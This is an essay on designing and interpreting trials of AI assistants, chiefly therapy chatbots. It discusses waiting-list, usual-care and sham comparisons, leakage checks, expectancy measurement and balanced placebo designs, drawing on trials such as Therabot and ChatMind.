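The simplest explanation for the gap is that usual care often includes some treatment, and the treatment helps. In that case waiting lists don't distort the results, because therapy has a bigger advantage over no treatment than over some treatment. Cuijpers and colleagues suggest an additional cause, which is that people who have been promised treatment wait for it before trying to change, whereas people in usual care get on with tackling their problems. If so, the waiting list delays recovery that would have happened without the therapy, and comparing the therapy with a waiting list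 overstates its benefit.

To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to compare waiting lists with groups that get no treatment and no promise of any. Furukawa and colleagues made that comparison in 2014 and found that people on waiting lists did worse. They called the waiting list a possible "nocebo", meaning something that harms people because of what they expect from it. Tong, Ho and colleagues (2023) dispute this in *Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants*. They examined the comparison groups in 107 trials of digital therapy for depression and found that people on waiting lists improved by 0.29 standard deviations between 9 and 24 weeks. This rules out the claim that waiting leaves people worse than they started, but they may still have improved less than they would have without a waiting list.

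Cuijpers and colleagues also mention disappointment. People are often disappointed to be assigned to the comparison group, but those on a waiting list may be less so because they will be treated later. Being less disappointed should by itself help them, so disappointment could explain the gap only if it makes people look harder for help elsewhere.

An effect measured against a waiting list is likely to be about 0.3 larger than one measured against usual care. Cuijpers and colleagues excluded treatments without human support, so this figure may not apply exactly to chatbots.

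### What chatbots have been compared with

The best-known trial of a therapy chatbot compared the chatbot with a waiting list. Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, 2025) tested Therabot, a language model that they had trained further on dialogues written by experts. Through advertisements on Meta's platforms, they recruited 210 adults who had clinically significant symptoms of depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 of them Therabot, with daily prompts for four weeks and optional use for another four, and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

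The table shows the average fall in PHQ-9 scores reported in *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, the National Elf Service's summary and critique of the trial.

| Weeks since the start | Therabot | Waiting list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.13 points | 2.63 points | 3.50 points |
| 8 | 7.93 points | 4.22 points | 3.71 points |

Dividing the differences by the standard deviation of the changes, about 6 points, gives a d of roughly 0.58 at four weeks and 0.62 at eight. The trial also found effects of 0.84 and 0.79 for anxiety, and 0.82 and 0.63 for concerns about weight.

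People on the waiting list improved 43% as much as Therabot's users after four weeks and 53% as much after eight. Publicity about the trial has tended to leave this out. *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026), published by Dartmouth, where the researchers work, reports "an average 51% reduction in depressive symptoms" among users. That figure compares users' symptoms before and after using Therabot, and people on the waiting list improved about half as much.

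Comparing Therabot with usual care instead of a waiting list might have more than halved its measured effect. If usual care would have beaten the waiting list by 0.33, as in Barth and colleagues' network meta-analysis, Therabot's effect against usual care would have been about 0.58 − 0.33 = 0.25. Detecting an effect that small takes about 256 people per group, more than the whole trial enrolled. This estimate is rough, and the true figure could be higher or lower. About 27% of the participants were already receiving some other treatment, so the waiting list was partly usual care.

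The treatment also included some help from trained staff, who checked Therabot's replies after it sent them. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies. Heinz and colleagues call for trials with an active comparison group, and for comparisons with the same amount of in-person therapy.

In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller trial that can show more about what a therapy chatbot adds, because it had two comparison groups. For three weeks, 44 people used ChatMind, an app that leads users through structured, solution-focused therapy. Another 60 used ordinary ChatGPT. The researchers asked them to talk to it three times a week about whatever was bothering them, as if it were a therapy chatbot. The remaining 43 only filled in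 questionnaires.

PHQ-9 scores fell by 2.67 points more with ChatMind (d = 0.47) and 2.47 points more with ChatGPT (d = 0.44) than with assessment only. The two chatbots differed by 0.19 points (d = 0.03). Neither did significantly better than assessment only on anxiety, well-being or a second depression questionnaire that also measures how much symptoms interfere with daily life.

The trial comparing ChatMind, a purpose-built therapy app, with ChatGPT provides no evidence that the app's therapeutic structure helps, but it is too small to show that it doesn't. The confidence interval for the difference between them runs from a d of 0.46 in ChatMind's favour to 0.39 in ChatGPT's, so either could have a useful advantage. Kuta and colleagues describe the trial as a pilot and had planned for an effect of 1.24, which needs only 16 people per group. By the same rule of thumb, reliably detecting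 a difference of 0.2 between two chatbots would take 400 people per group.

The advantage that both chatbots had over assessment only is also hard to interpret. Everyone in the trial knew which group they were in, and their only reward was access to ChatMind. The assessment-only group had to wait three weeks for that access, so it was in effect a waiting-list group. The researchers also told its members not to use any chatbot for psychological help in the meantime. Many participants came through a well-being app owned by ChatMind's parent company, and on average they were keen on AI. They may have expected a lot from either chatbot, and expectation alone could have produced some or all of the shared improvement.

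Pooling trials makes the estimates more precise but doesn't remove this problem. The latest meta-analysis of generative AI for mental health, published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in November 2026, covers 20 randomised trials. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the meta-analysis found an effect size of 0.21 for depression, with a confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.41. A stricter interval, which allows for variation between trials, includes zero. For anxiety, the effect was 0.14 and not significant. Fourteen of the trials had a high risk of bias and only two had a low risk.

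Earlier estimates were higher. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of AI-based conversational agents for promoting mental health*, which covers studies published before late May 2023, gives an effect of 0.64 for depression from 15 trials. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* gives 0.40 for depression from ten trials and almost exactly zero for anxiety from eight. These figures don't show that chatbots have become less effective, because the reviews cover different programs and users, and each average depends partly on how many of its trials used a weak comparison group.

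*Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, a review of trials in students, reports separate results for different comparison groups. Chatbots reduced depression by 0.41 compared with inactive or low-intensity alternatives, such as waiting, but had no reliable advantage over another conversational program. We would expect this pattern if much of the benefit comes from having something to talk to. However, the first result comes from three comparisons and the second from two, and the second result's confidence interval is wide enough to include a large effect in either direction.

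*The effectiveness of CBT-based NLP-enabled AI conversational agents for mental health intervention* pooled 15 trials of chatbots based on cognitive behavioural therapy and found that the higher-quality trials reported larger effects. But quality ratings cover many things besides the comparison group, and a carefully run trial can still use a waiting list.

No one has yet counted how often trials of language-model chatbots use each type of comparison group. Druart and colleagues have published a plan to do so for studies from 2023 onwards, in all areas of health, but they had not begun screening studies when they submitted it. Two reviewers will record each study's comparison group, whether the researchers justified it, and whether it suits the research question. They won't rank comparison groups on a single scale, because whether a waiting list, for example, is a good choice depends on the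 question.

### Matching the comparison to the question

Tappin argues that the verdict on an assistant depends on what its users would otherwise have done. This also applies outside mental health. In two experiments that Tappin cites, people answered questions about crime rates and vaccine safety after using ChatGPT, searching the internet or doing neither. Those who used ChatGPT had more accurate beliefs than those who did neither, but not detectably more accurate than those who searched. In other studies, chatbot users sometimes ended up with less accurate beliefs than people who read material written by experts.

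The issue also arises in law. The European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative AI systems that lead people into harmful decisions they "would not have otherwise taken". Tappin found nothing in the Act or its guidelines about what "otherwise" refers to. It could mean no AI, a different version of the same AI, or advice from someone else.

Three questions come up most often in trials of assistants. The first is whether people are better off with the assistant than with the little help they can get now. For people who would otherwise get nothing, the closest comparison is a waiting list or an assessment-only group, and for everyone else it is usual care. Nicholas Jacobson, one of Therabot's developers, makes a strong case that many people would get nothing. In Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), he says that the United States has about 1,600 patients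 with depression or anxiety for every available provider. Even so, Tappin points out that people have many alternatives to waiting. And if the promise of treatment holds people back, a trial's waiting list may understate how well they would do on their own.

Developers more often want to know whether a design choice, such as a therapeutic technique or a less flattering manner, makes an assistant more useful. Comparing the assistant with a waiting list can't show this, because any reasonably pleasant assistant might do better than a waiting list. The comparison has to be a sham or another assistant that lacks the feature, as in Kuta and colleagues' comparison of ChatMind with ChatGPT. These trials need the most participants, because the differences are small.

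The third question is whether an assistant can replace a person, and answering it requires a comparison with a person. Tappin criticises Dartmouth's press release and the news coverage for suggesting that Therabot rivalled human therapy, when nobody in the trial had been assigned to a therapist. Anat Schoshani and colleagues did make this comparison, assigning university students with psychological distress to conditions that included a conversational AI platform and face-to-face group therapy. After 12 weeks, anxiety was lower with the AI, according to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026). The comparison was with group therapy for students, and one-to-one therapy might have done better. The researchers, quoted in Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*, think the AI is probably best used alongside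 other care or as an early step.

An assistant on general release has users in all these positions at once. Imagine that half the users of the invented assistant would otherwise have waited, 30% would have had usual care, and 20% would have seen a therapist and improved by 8 points. If each group responds to the assistant in the same way, the average benefit is

0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × (−2) = 2.5 points.

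The assistant helps on average, but a fifth of its users end up 2 points worse off than they would have been without it. If it became popular enough to draw more people away from therapists, the average would fall even though the assistant hadn't changed.

To make this calculation for a real assistant, researchers would need to know what its use replaces, and for whom. Tappin suggests borrowing methods from research on social media, such as having people keep time-use diaries or give up the product for a while. Surveys are easier to run, but people may not remember how they used to spend their time, or know what they would do now without the assistant.

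## Designing a sham assistant

A placebo pill looks like the drug but lacks its active ingredient. Patients in both groups of a drug trial see the same doctors, hear the same explanation and have the same reason to hope, so a difference between the groups comes from the active ingredient. Talking treatments have no equivalent, because attention, explanation and technique all reach the patient through the same conversation.

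Enck and Zipfel describe a trial in which acupuncturists gave sham acupuncture to patients with irritable bowel syndrome. Some patients also received 20 minutes of scripted, attentive conversation, which doubled the response to the sham on most measures. Researchers testing a drug would want to cancel out the effect of such warmth, but in psychotherapy the warmth may be part of the treatment.

Software has the same problem. *Appropriate controls for digital therapeutic clinical trials* (Lutz, Offidani and colleagues, 2022) cites a warning from the US Food and Drug Administration that it may be hard to build a placebo that seems to work like the real program "but delivers no therapy". Using an engaging app every day can resemble behavioural activation, a depression treatment in which people do more things they enjoy. In one trial of an app for schizophrenia, the sham app showed only a countdown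 to the end of the study. Its users still improved on some secondary measures and did not do significantly worse than users of the real app.

### Does a sham that listens remove noise or benefit?

In 1936 the psychologist Saul Rosenzweig observed that different therapies seemed to get similar results, and suggested that they worked through factors they had in common. *The Role of Common Factors in Psychotherapy Outcomes* (Cuijpers, Reijnders and Huibers, 2019) reviews the dispute that followed. Jerome Frank listed four common factors: a working relationship, a credible explanation of the problem, a structured set of procedures and a healing setting. In Wampold's more recent version, the relationship helps in itself, the explanation gives hope, and the techniques get people to do healthy things. The opposing view is that therapies work mainly through techniques that correct something specific,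 such as a depressed person's distorted thoughts.

If Wampold is right, a warm sham with a plausible explanation contains most of the treatment, so comparing the two will miss most of the treatment's benefit. The comparison will miss little that matters if the opposing view is right.

The evidence doesn't settle whether some therapies work better than others. In 30 comparisons, supportive counselling did worse than other therapies for depression by 0.20 standard deviations, but the gap depended heavily on which therapy the researchers favoured. Researchers may give a therapy they don't believe in fewer sessions or less well-trained therapists, and critics call the result an "intent-to-fail" treatment. Other gaps are harder to explain this way. For post-traumatic stress, a therapy that uses eye movements beat cognitive behavioural therapy by 0.43 standard deviations, though both are genuine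 treatments with committed supporters.

Equal results wouldn't prove that common factors are responsible either, because two techniques could lead to the same recovery in different ways. For example, learning to question gloomy thoughts may help someone start seeing friends again, while starting to see friends may itself reduce gloomy thoughts.

Component studies are more informative, because they compare a therapy with the same therapy minus one part. In 16 such studies of depression, the full version did better, with an effect size of 0.21. But nearly all had fewer than a fifth of the participants they needed, and only one had a low risk of bias. Cuijpers and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows whether therapies work through common factors, specific factors or both.

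They also report a rough estimate, from an earlier meta-analysis of supportive counselling, that 33% of patients' improvement came from causes outside the therapy, 50% from common factors and 17% from specific techniques. They warn against relying on these figures, because the researchers' preferences and weak methods affected the trials behind them. The invented trial happens to have the same proportions. Of the assistant group's 6 points of improvement, 2 would have happened on a waiting list, the sham adds 3, and the ingredient under test adds 1.

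The 3 points don't matter to a developer deciding whether to keep the ingredient, since any decent conversation would provide them, but they may be most of the benefit to a user, apart from any part that reflects polite answers to the questionnaire. A trial with a sham as its only control would detect the 1 point but not the other 3.

*Almost 90 Years of Common Factors*, a viewpoint article, questions the assumption that every ingredient is either common or specific. Trial designers don't need that assumption, because they can test any ingredient, including warmth, if they can build a version of the assistant without it.

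### Building the sham

The first step is to name the ingredient precisely enough that a stranger could mark every place it occurs in a transcript. "Therapeutic skill" is too vague, but "a suggestion that depends on something the user has said" would do.

Researchers then change only the ingredient and keep everything else the same, including the model, tone, length of replies, session time and interface. *Challenges With the Use of Digital Sham* (Bos, Preller and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial of a phone program for anxiety. Users saw a threatening word and a neutral word, and then a letter in place of the neutral one, which was meant to train their attention away from threats. In the sham, the letter replaced either word at random. Both groups improved by similar amounts, and more than a waiting-list group. The sessions seem to have helped, but not because of where the letter appeared,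 which was the supposed ingredient.

Few shams are this exact. Bos and colleagues found 313 comparative studies of digital treatments for psychiatric and neurological conditions, of which 68 used a digital sham. None of the research teams had validated their sham beforehand. In 48 studies they replaced the treatment's active ingredient with something neutral, and in six they removed it. Seven studies used an ingredient meant for a different problem, and seven used a weaker dose of the active ingredient, which might still work.

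With a language model, it is usually best to replace the component being tested with something else. If researchers only tell the model to stop giving advice, its replies get shorter and users may notice that something is missing. Researchers can instead tell it to replace the advice with, for example, a summary of what the user has said.

The sham also has to be well made. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?* suggests that supporters of each therapy in a trial should plan and supervise their own arm. Similarly, a separate team could try to build the best possible assistant without the ingredient being tested.

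Next, researchers check that users find both versions equally credible. None of the 14 trials that Lutz and colleagues reviewed reported whether participants had guessed which version they had. *Development of a Sham Smartphone App for Opioid Use Disorder* (Gallegos, Potter and colleagues, 2025) describes a sham that a team in Texas tested before using it. The real app gives tailored guidance to people in treatment for opioid addiction. The sham has the same colours, buttons and login page, but offers true-or-false questions and general facts about drugs. After four weeks, 19 of the 20 people interviewed said they had believed it was a real treatment, and satisfaction averaged 91%. Depression scores on the PHQ-9 did not change significantly.

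This is more than most teams do, but it doesn't show that the sham is both convincing and inert. The researchers had described the app as a source of information and didn't mention a sham until the final interview, so participants had little reason to be suspicious. Most said that the app wouldn't change their drug use, but users of the real app might be more hopeful. The two versions would then differ in users' expectations as well as in content. With only 21 participants, the result for depression is consistent with anything from an improvement of about 2 points to a worsening of about 4.

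The last step is to check the transcripts for leakage, which means the ingredient turning up in the sham. It can also be missing from the full version. If the ingredient helps everyone who gets it equally, then

observed difference = true effect × (share of the assistant group who got it − share of the sham group who got it).

If the ingredient improves scores by 1 point, and 90% of the assistant group and 30% of the sham group get it, the expected difference between the groups is 1 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.6 points. With a standard deviation of 5, d is 0.12, compared with 0.2 if everyone in the assistant group and no one in the sham group got the ingredient. The trial therefore needs about 1,100 people per group instead of 400.

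### Two worked examples

The table applies these steps to tailored advice and to candid disagreement.

| | Tailored advice | Candid disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| **Full version** | Suggests steps that depend on what the user has described | Tells users politely when it thinks they are mistaken |
| **Sham** | Gives advice that the full version wrote for someone else with a similar problem | Asks a neutral question at the points where the full version would disagree |
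| **Keep equal** | Number, length and practicality of suggestions | Warmth, and willingness to agree when the user is right |
| **Leakage check** | Can a rater tell whom the advice is for? | How often does each version contradict the user? |

Borrowed advice keeps the amount and quality of suggestions the same, but users may notice that it doesn't fit. Enck and Zipfel say that patients in biofeedback trials realise at once when they are seeing somebody else's signals. Advice on low mood is more interchangeable, and researchers can remove details such as names and jobs. To check for leakage, they could show a rater one piece of advice and descriptions of five users with similar problems, and ask which user it was for. Raters should be right about 20% of the time for the sham, the rate expected from guessing, and much more often for the full version.

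Candid disagreement is harder to remove, because the sham has to say something in its place. If the sham agrees instead, the trial compares candour with flattery and can't show whether candour helped or flattery did harm. Having the sham ask a neutral question avoids this problem, but users may mistake neutrality for agreement, as Cheng and colleagues observed. Researchers should therefore ask users afterwards what they think the assistant's opinion was.

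The full version may also fail to disagree with users. Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026), in *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, point out that a model instructed both to comfort users and to challenge them tends to only comfort them. Their chatbot therefore uses the model twice at every turn, once to write the reply and once to check progress, including whether the chatbot has challenged the user's belief yet.

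Another difficulty is that many users say nothing that calls for disagreement. If 30% of users say something that does, and candour improves their outcomes by d = 0.2, the average effect across all users is only 0.06, and the trial needs about 4,400 people per group.

Researchers can avoid this by giving everyone the same assistant at first and randomising people only when the model finds something to dispute. The two groups have had the same treatment up to that moment, so the comparison is fair. The trial then needs 400 people per group again, although researchers would have to start about 2,700 conversations to find those 800 people.

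### A warm sham that gives no substantive help

A developer may want to know whether an assistant helps users in ways that kindness alone would not. To test this, the developer can compare the assistant with a sham that is just as warm and remembers what users have told it, but gives no information, suggestions, new interpretations or disagreement. The sham must not be sycophantic either. For example, it can tell a user that a quarrel sounds painful without saying who was right.

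Users will ask the sham assistant what they should do. If it avoids the question every time, they may become annoyed or realise that they have the sham. Telling both groups at the start that the sessions are for talking things through would help, but probably wouldn't solve the problem completely.

Suppose that in the invented trial, users of the sham and users of the assistant both improve by 6 points. If people on a waiting list improved by 2, then both versions produced 4 points of improvement, and the assistant's advice and information added no detectable benefit beyond that of its attention, its warmth and users' expectations. If people on the waiting list also improved by 6, neither version had any effect. Researchers couldn't tell these cases apart without a third group, which is why Bos and colleagues and Lutz and colleagues both recommend trials with three groups.

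A tie doesn't prove that two versions are equally good. With 200 people in each group, the trial could miss an advantage of about 1 point, which is as large as the one it was meant to detect.

When a treatment and a sham work about equally well, researchers tend to blame the sham. Of the 32 trials in which Bos and colleagues could compare improvement in the treatment and sham groups, the two groups improved about equally in ten. Only a few of those research teams concluded that their treatment didn't work. Most suggested that the sham had been too engaging or had contained an active ingredient.

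When a treatment does no better than its sham, the reason may sometimes be that the sham also helped. One sham for an anxiety treatment was a commercial video game that rewarded children for persevering, which could plausibly build confidence. But if researchers explain every tie this way, a trial can never show that the treatment failed.

Bos and colleagues, some of whom work for the drug company Roche, suggest a reasonable rule for interpreting a tie between a sham and the real treatment. If the sham differed only in the ingredient being tested, and its users were no more engaged than users of the real treatment, the ingredient probably doesn't work. If the sham's users were more engaged, the extra engagement may have hidden a real effect. Researchers could apply this rule to few existing trials, because only 11 of the 43 with results reported how engaged or satisfied the sham's users were.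 The rule would be more convincing if researchers committed to it before seeing the results.

### Is a conversation about hobbies a sham?

In their trial of 2,302 UK adults, Luettgau and colleagues compared 20 minutes of advice from GPT-4o with 20 minutes of talk about hobbies. The eight advice groups covered every combination of three choices about the model's instructions: whether to emphasise safety, whether to ask for concrete steps, and whether to include the user's personal details and questionnaire answers. For the hobby group, the model's only special instruction was to stay on that subject. The researchers also used GPT-4o to classify the transcripts, and it labelled 98.5% of conversations as keeping to the assigned topic.

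Right after the conversation, the advice groups' combined well-being score was 0.09 lower than the hobby group's (95% interval: 0.03 to 0.15 lower). At the follow-up two to three weeks later, the gap had shrunk to 0.02 (95% interval: 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher). Any lasting advantage of advice over hobby talk was therefore probably no more than 0.04, about half the size of the initial gap.

Luettgau and colleagues chose hobby talk to separate the effect of discussing a problem from the effect of any pleasant conversation with an AI. It suits that purpose well because both groups had the same model, interface and session time.

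Hobby talk is a weaker sham for testing advice. GPT-4o made about 0.4 suggestions per exchange even when discussing hobbies, and 59.5% of the hobby group later said they had followed its advice, compared with 75.6% of the advice groups. Its replies were also longer in the advice groups, and the topics differed. If going over a problem lowers people's mood and talking about a hobby lifts it, the difference in topic could have hidden a benefit from the advice.

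Hobby talk might even be a treatment. Someone who talks about painting for 20 minutes, gets a suggestion and paints that weekend has done something close to behavioural activation. The trial can't rule this out, because it had no group without a conversation. But well-being at follow-up was roughly back to where it had started, whichever conversation people had, so it is more likely that neither had much lasting effect than that both helped equally. Most participants had fairly minor problems, so they may have had little room to improve.

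The trial also included a better sham for one ingredient, tailoring. The model had the user's personal details and questionnaire answers in only half of the advice groups. Topic and session time were the same in both halves, and the model made suggestions about equally often. With the details, 77.7% of people followed the advice, compared with 73.6% without them, and well-being at follow-up was 0.05 higher (interval 0.01 to 0.08). The true effect of tailoring may be larger, because the model without the details could still respond to whatever users typed. But people who got the more personal advice were no better off at follow-up than people who had talked about hobbies.

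To test the effect of advice, researchers could have all participants discuss a personal problem with the model, but instruct it to make no suggestions to one group. The groups would then differ in whether they received advice, but not in topic.

### A trial without a sham

Menzel and colleagues also tested a single conversation of about 20 minutes, but their comparison group had no conversation. They recruited 254 adults in the United States and the United Kingdom who had been through a break-up, on average 18 months earlier. They assigned 121 to a chatbot called *overit*, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 133 to fill in surveys only. The chatbot asks about the break-up and looks for a belief that may be keeping the person upset, such as not being good enough. It goes through the evidence for and against the belief and helps the person imagine other explanations.

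After seven days, distress had fallen by 9.23 points with the chatbot and 3.68 points with surveys only (d = 0.70), though about a third of the participants did not answer at that point. After roughly five weeks, it had fallen by 9.84 and 7.26 points (d = 0.26). Most of the difference had disappeared because the comparison group had continued to recover. Menzel and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have sped up recovery without changing people's eventual level of distress, which would still benefit someone who is miserable now.

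The trial can't show what produced the effect. Challenging the belief may have helped, but so may telling the story, getting a sympathetic response or expecting to feel better. Unlike the comparison group, the chatbot's users also saw their distress score, converted into a "breakup recovery score" out of 100, which could have influenced their later answers. Menzel and colleagues acknowledge these problems, but point out that the users' distress did not rebound in the later survey, which showed no score.

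The comparison group is only one possible reason for the striking contrast with the hobby trial. Menzel and colleagues recruited people who had been through a specific painful event and measured distress about that event, whereas Luettgau and colleagues measured general well-being in a cross-section of the public. Still, the hobby group had 20 minutes of an AI's attention, unlike the people who only filled in surveys.

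Menzel and colleagues propose next comparing *overit* with a chatbot that offers empathy and reflection but doesn't challenge beliefs. Both groups should also see their scores, or neither should. If challenging beliefs adds a d of 0.2 to the effect of a sympathetic conversation, the trial would need about 400 people per group, more than three times as many as they assigned to *overit*.

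## Separating the effect of belief from the effect of the assistant

Users may expect less help from a sham assistant, even a well-made one, than from the real one, and this difference can affect the result. Expectancy is a person's belief, before or during treatment, about how much it will help. Drug trials keep expectancy equal by blinding, which means that neither the patients nor their doctors know who has the real pill. Enck and Zipfel regard this as impossible in psychotherapy. The therapist knows which treatment they are giving, and the patient sees everything the therapist does.

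Blinding the provider is easier with an assistant than with a therapist. A therapist may deliver a sham treatment half-heartedly, but the same model can run both versions of an assistant on instructions that don't mention a trial. Users are harder to blind than the model, because the replies can reveal which version they have even if the researchers don't.

### How belief affects the results

Hope can make people feel better, but it can also just make them answer more favourably, for example by reporting low mood on "several days" instead of "more than half the days". The score alone can't show which happened.

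Hróbjartsson, Emanuelsson and colleagues tried to measure the combined effect in *Bias due to lack of patient blinding in clinical trials* (2014). They found 12 trials, with 3,869 patients, that compared a treatment with a control both among patients who knew which one they were getting and among patients who didn't. On average, the treatment's effect on self-reported outcomes was 0.56 standard deviations larger among patients who knew. In the two trials that also used observers' ratings, those ratings showed no such exaggeration.

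The figure of 0.56 probably overstates the problem for assistants. Ten of the trials tested acupuncture, and in those the calculation effectively compares sham acupuncture with no acupuncture, so it includes any real relief from an hour of care and attention. The other two trials, of distant healing and a herbal cold remedy, gave 0.17, with a confidence interval that includes zero. In *The impact of blinding on trial results*, Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023) reviewed 47 studies and concluded, with low certainty, that unblinded trials may overestimate benefits, but only modestly. One large study in their review, MetaBLIND, found no difference.

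Even a small bias could matter in the invented trial, because a bias of 0.17 standard deviations equals 0.85 points on the PHQ-9, nearly as much as the assistant's whole advantage over the sham.

Expectancy also depends on what participants hear about their chances of getting the real treatment. Enck and Zipfel cite an analysis of antidepressant trials in which a 10% higher probability of getting the drug was associated with a 1.8% higher probability of responding to the drug and a 2.6% higher probability of responding to the placebo. Telling participants that they will all get "one of two AI assistants" may therefore produce more improvement in both groups than telling them they have a 50% chance of getting a sham.

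### Measuring expectancy

Researchers who can't make expectancy equal can at least check whether it was. The usual tool is the Credibility/Expectancy Questionnaire, which Devilly and Borkovec (2000), in *Psychometric properties of the credibility/expectancy questionnaire*, tested on three groups of patients. It has six questions in two sets. People answer the first set according to what they think:

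1. How logical does the therapy seem?
2. How successful will it be in reducing your symptoms?
3. How confident would you be in recommending it to a friend with similar problems?
4. How much improvement do you think will occur?

They then close their eyes for a few moments and answer two more according to what they feel:

5. How much do you feel that the therapy will help?
6. How much improvement do you feel will occur?

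The first three questions measure credibility (whether the treatment makes sense) and the last three measure expectancy. Questions 4 and 6 use a scale from 0% to 100% and the others run from 1 to 9, so researchers convert each answer to standard deviations from the average before adding them up. Scores were fairly stable over a week, with correlations of 0.75 for credibility and 0.82 for expectancy.

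People can't judge a treatment until they know what it involves, but if they are asked too late, their answers will partly reflect how well it is going. Devilly and Borkovec's participants therefore answered after hearing the rationale, either before treatment started or at the end of the first session. The researchers promised that therapists would not see the answers, so participants had less reason to be polite.

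For an assistant, it makes sense to ask users the credibility questions twice, once after the explanation and once after the first conversation, when they have seen how their version behaves. But the assistant's behavior partly determines the second set of answers. A flattering version may seem more credible because it flatters, and the question about recommending the treatment to a friend is almost the same as one in the CSQ-8 satisfaction questionnaire. Researchers who statistically adjust for the second set of answers might therefore remove some of the effect they are trying to measure.

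The evidence on whether expectancy predicts improvement is mixed. In Devilly and Borkovec's samples, expectancy correlated with some outcomes but not others, and credibility correlated with none. *Distinct positive and negative dimensions of psychotherapy treatment expectations* cites meta-analyses that found a small but reliable link between expectancy and outcome. *A Scoping Review of Amenable Patient-Specific Predictors of Treatment Failure* lists several studies in which low expectancy predicted dropping out or not responding, and several in which it didn't.

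Suppose expectancy has a correlation of 0.2 with improvement, entirely because expectancy causes improvement. If expectancy starts out half a standard deviation higher among the assistant's users than among the sham's, the assistant's users will improve by an extra 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 standard deviations. This is half a point on the PHQ-9, or half of the assistant's advantage in the invented trial. With 200 people per group, even an observed expectancy gap of zero would rule out only true gaps larger than about 0.2 standard deviations.

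### Crossing what people receive with what they hear

A more ambitious approach, which placebo researchers call the balanced placebo design, is to manipulate belief directly. They randomly assign people to receive either the drug or a placebo, and separately randomise what they tell each person about it, so that half hear the truth and half hear something false. Here is how the invented trial might turn out with this design, with 100 people in each cell and results shown as average improvement on the PHQ-9.

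| | Hears "this is the assistant" | Hears "this is the sham" |
|---|---|---|
| **Receives the assistant** | 6 points | 4 points |
| **Receives the sham** | 5 points | 3 points |

The main effect of the assistant is the average difference between the rows. Both differences, 6 − 5 and 4 − 3, are 1, so the effect is 1 point. The main effect of belief is the average difference between the columns. Both differences, 6 − 4 and 5 − 3, are 2, so the effect is 2 points. The interaction is the difference between the two row differences, 1 − 1 = 0, which means the assistant helps equally whatever people believe.

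If the bottom right cell were 4 instead of 3, the assistant would add 1 point for people who think they have it and nothing for people who think they don't. Its main effect would fall to 0.5, the main effect of belief would fall to 1.5, and the interaction would be 1. An ordinary sham trial can't detect this interaction because it gives everyone the same information. *How Instructions, Learning, and Expectations Shape Pain and Neurobiological Responses* points out that subtracting the placebo group's result assumes that the effects of belief and treatment add up, and overestimates or underestimates the treatment's effect if they don't.

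When there is an interaction, the main effects are averages over situations that differ. *A novel provocation protocol to identify nocebo effects in clinical practice* describes another way to read the table, which measures both effects from the cell where people receive the placebo and know it. In the second version of the example, this gives 0 for the assistant and 1 for belief. Both readings are valid, but a developer whose users all know they have the real assistant would care most about the left-hand column, where the difference is 1.

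Interactions are hard to detect. In this trial of 400 people, each main effect has a standard error of 0.5 points, but the interaction has a standard error of 1 point, because it is a difference between two differences. Detecting an interaction as large as a main effect therefore takes four times as many people. The design also fails if participants don't believe what they're told, so researchers need to ask them what they thought they had received (a manipulation check).

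### AI and human feedback, truthfully and falsely labelled

Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026), in *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, used the crossed design with patients. They randomly assigned 263 adults with social anxiety disorder to six groups of 43 to 45. Five groups worked through a nine-week online course of cognitive behavioural therapy, with exercises such as facing feared social situations. Four of these also got written feedback on their homework about once a week. Either a person or an AI wrote the feedback, and the researchers told participants either the true source or the other one, so each of the four groups had a different combination of actual and stated source. The fifth group did the course without feedback, and the sixth was on a waiting list.

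OpenAI models drafted the AI feedback, and a licensed psychologist reviewed every message before it went out and changed none of them. Thirteen therapists, ten of them students near the end of their clinical training, wrote the human feedback. They knew the researchers might present their feedback as an AI's, but they didn't know for which patients.

Hlynsson and colleagues had good reason to expect that belief would matter. They cite an earlier trial in which patients with social anxiety took the antidepressant escitalopram, and those who thought it was a placebo responded less than a third as often as those who knew what it was. People also expected more from a human than from an AI. Before randomisation, 349 people filled in the Credibility/Expectancy Questionnaire twice, once imagining feedback from a therapist and once imagining feedback from an AI. The therapist scored 35.0 on average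 and the AI 30.0, and 74% of people rated the therapist higher.

The main outcome was the Social Phobia Inventory, which runs from 0 to 68, with higher scores meaning worse symptoms. Participants started at about 40. The table shows the estimated differences between groups at the end of treatment. A positive figure means the group named first had worse symptoms.

| Comparison | Difference (points) | 95% confidence interval |
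|---|---|---|
| AI feedback vs human feedback | 1.15 | −3.62 to 5.91 |
| Heard "AI" vs heard "human" | −0.73 | −5.52 to 4.06 |
| Interaction | −0.32 | −9.90 to 9.26 |
| Feedback vs no feedback | 0.96 | −4.69 to 6.60 |
| Any treatment vs waiting list | −13.64 | −17.96 to −9.31 |

The course worked far better than waiting, but neither the source of the feedback nor the label detectably affected symptoms or how participants rated their working relationship with the feedback's author. Better ratings did predict slightly lower symptoms later.

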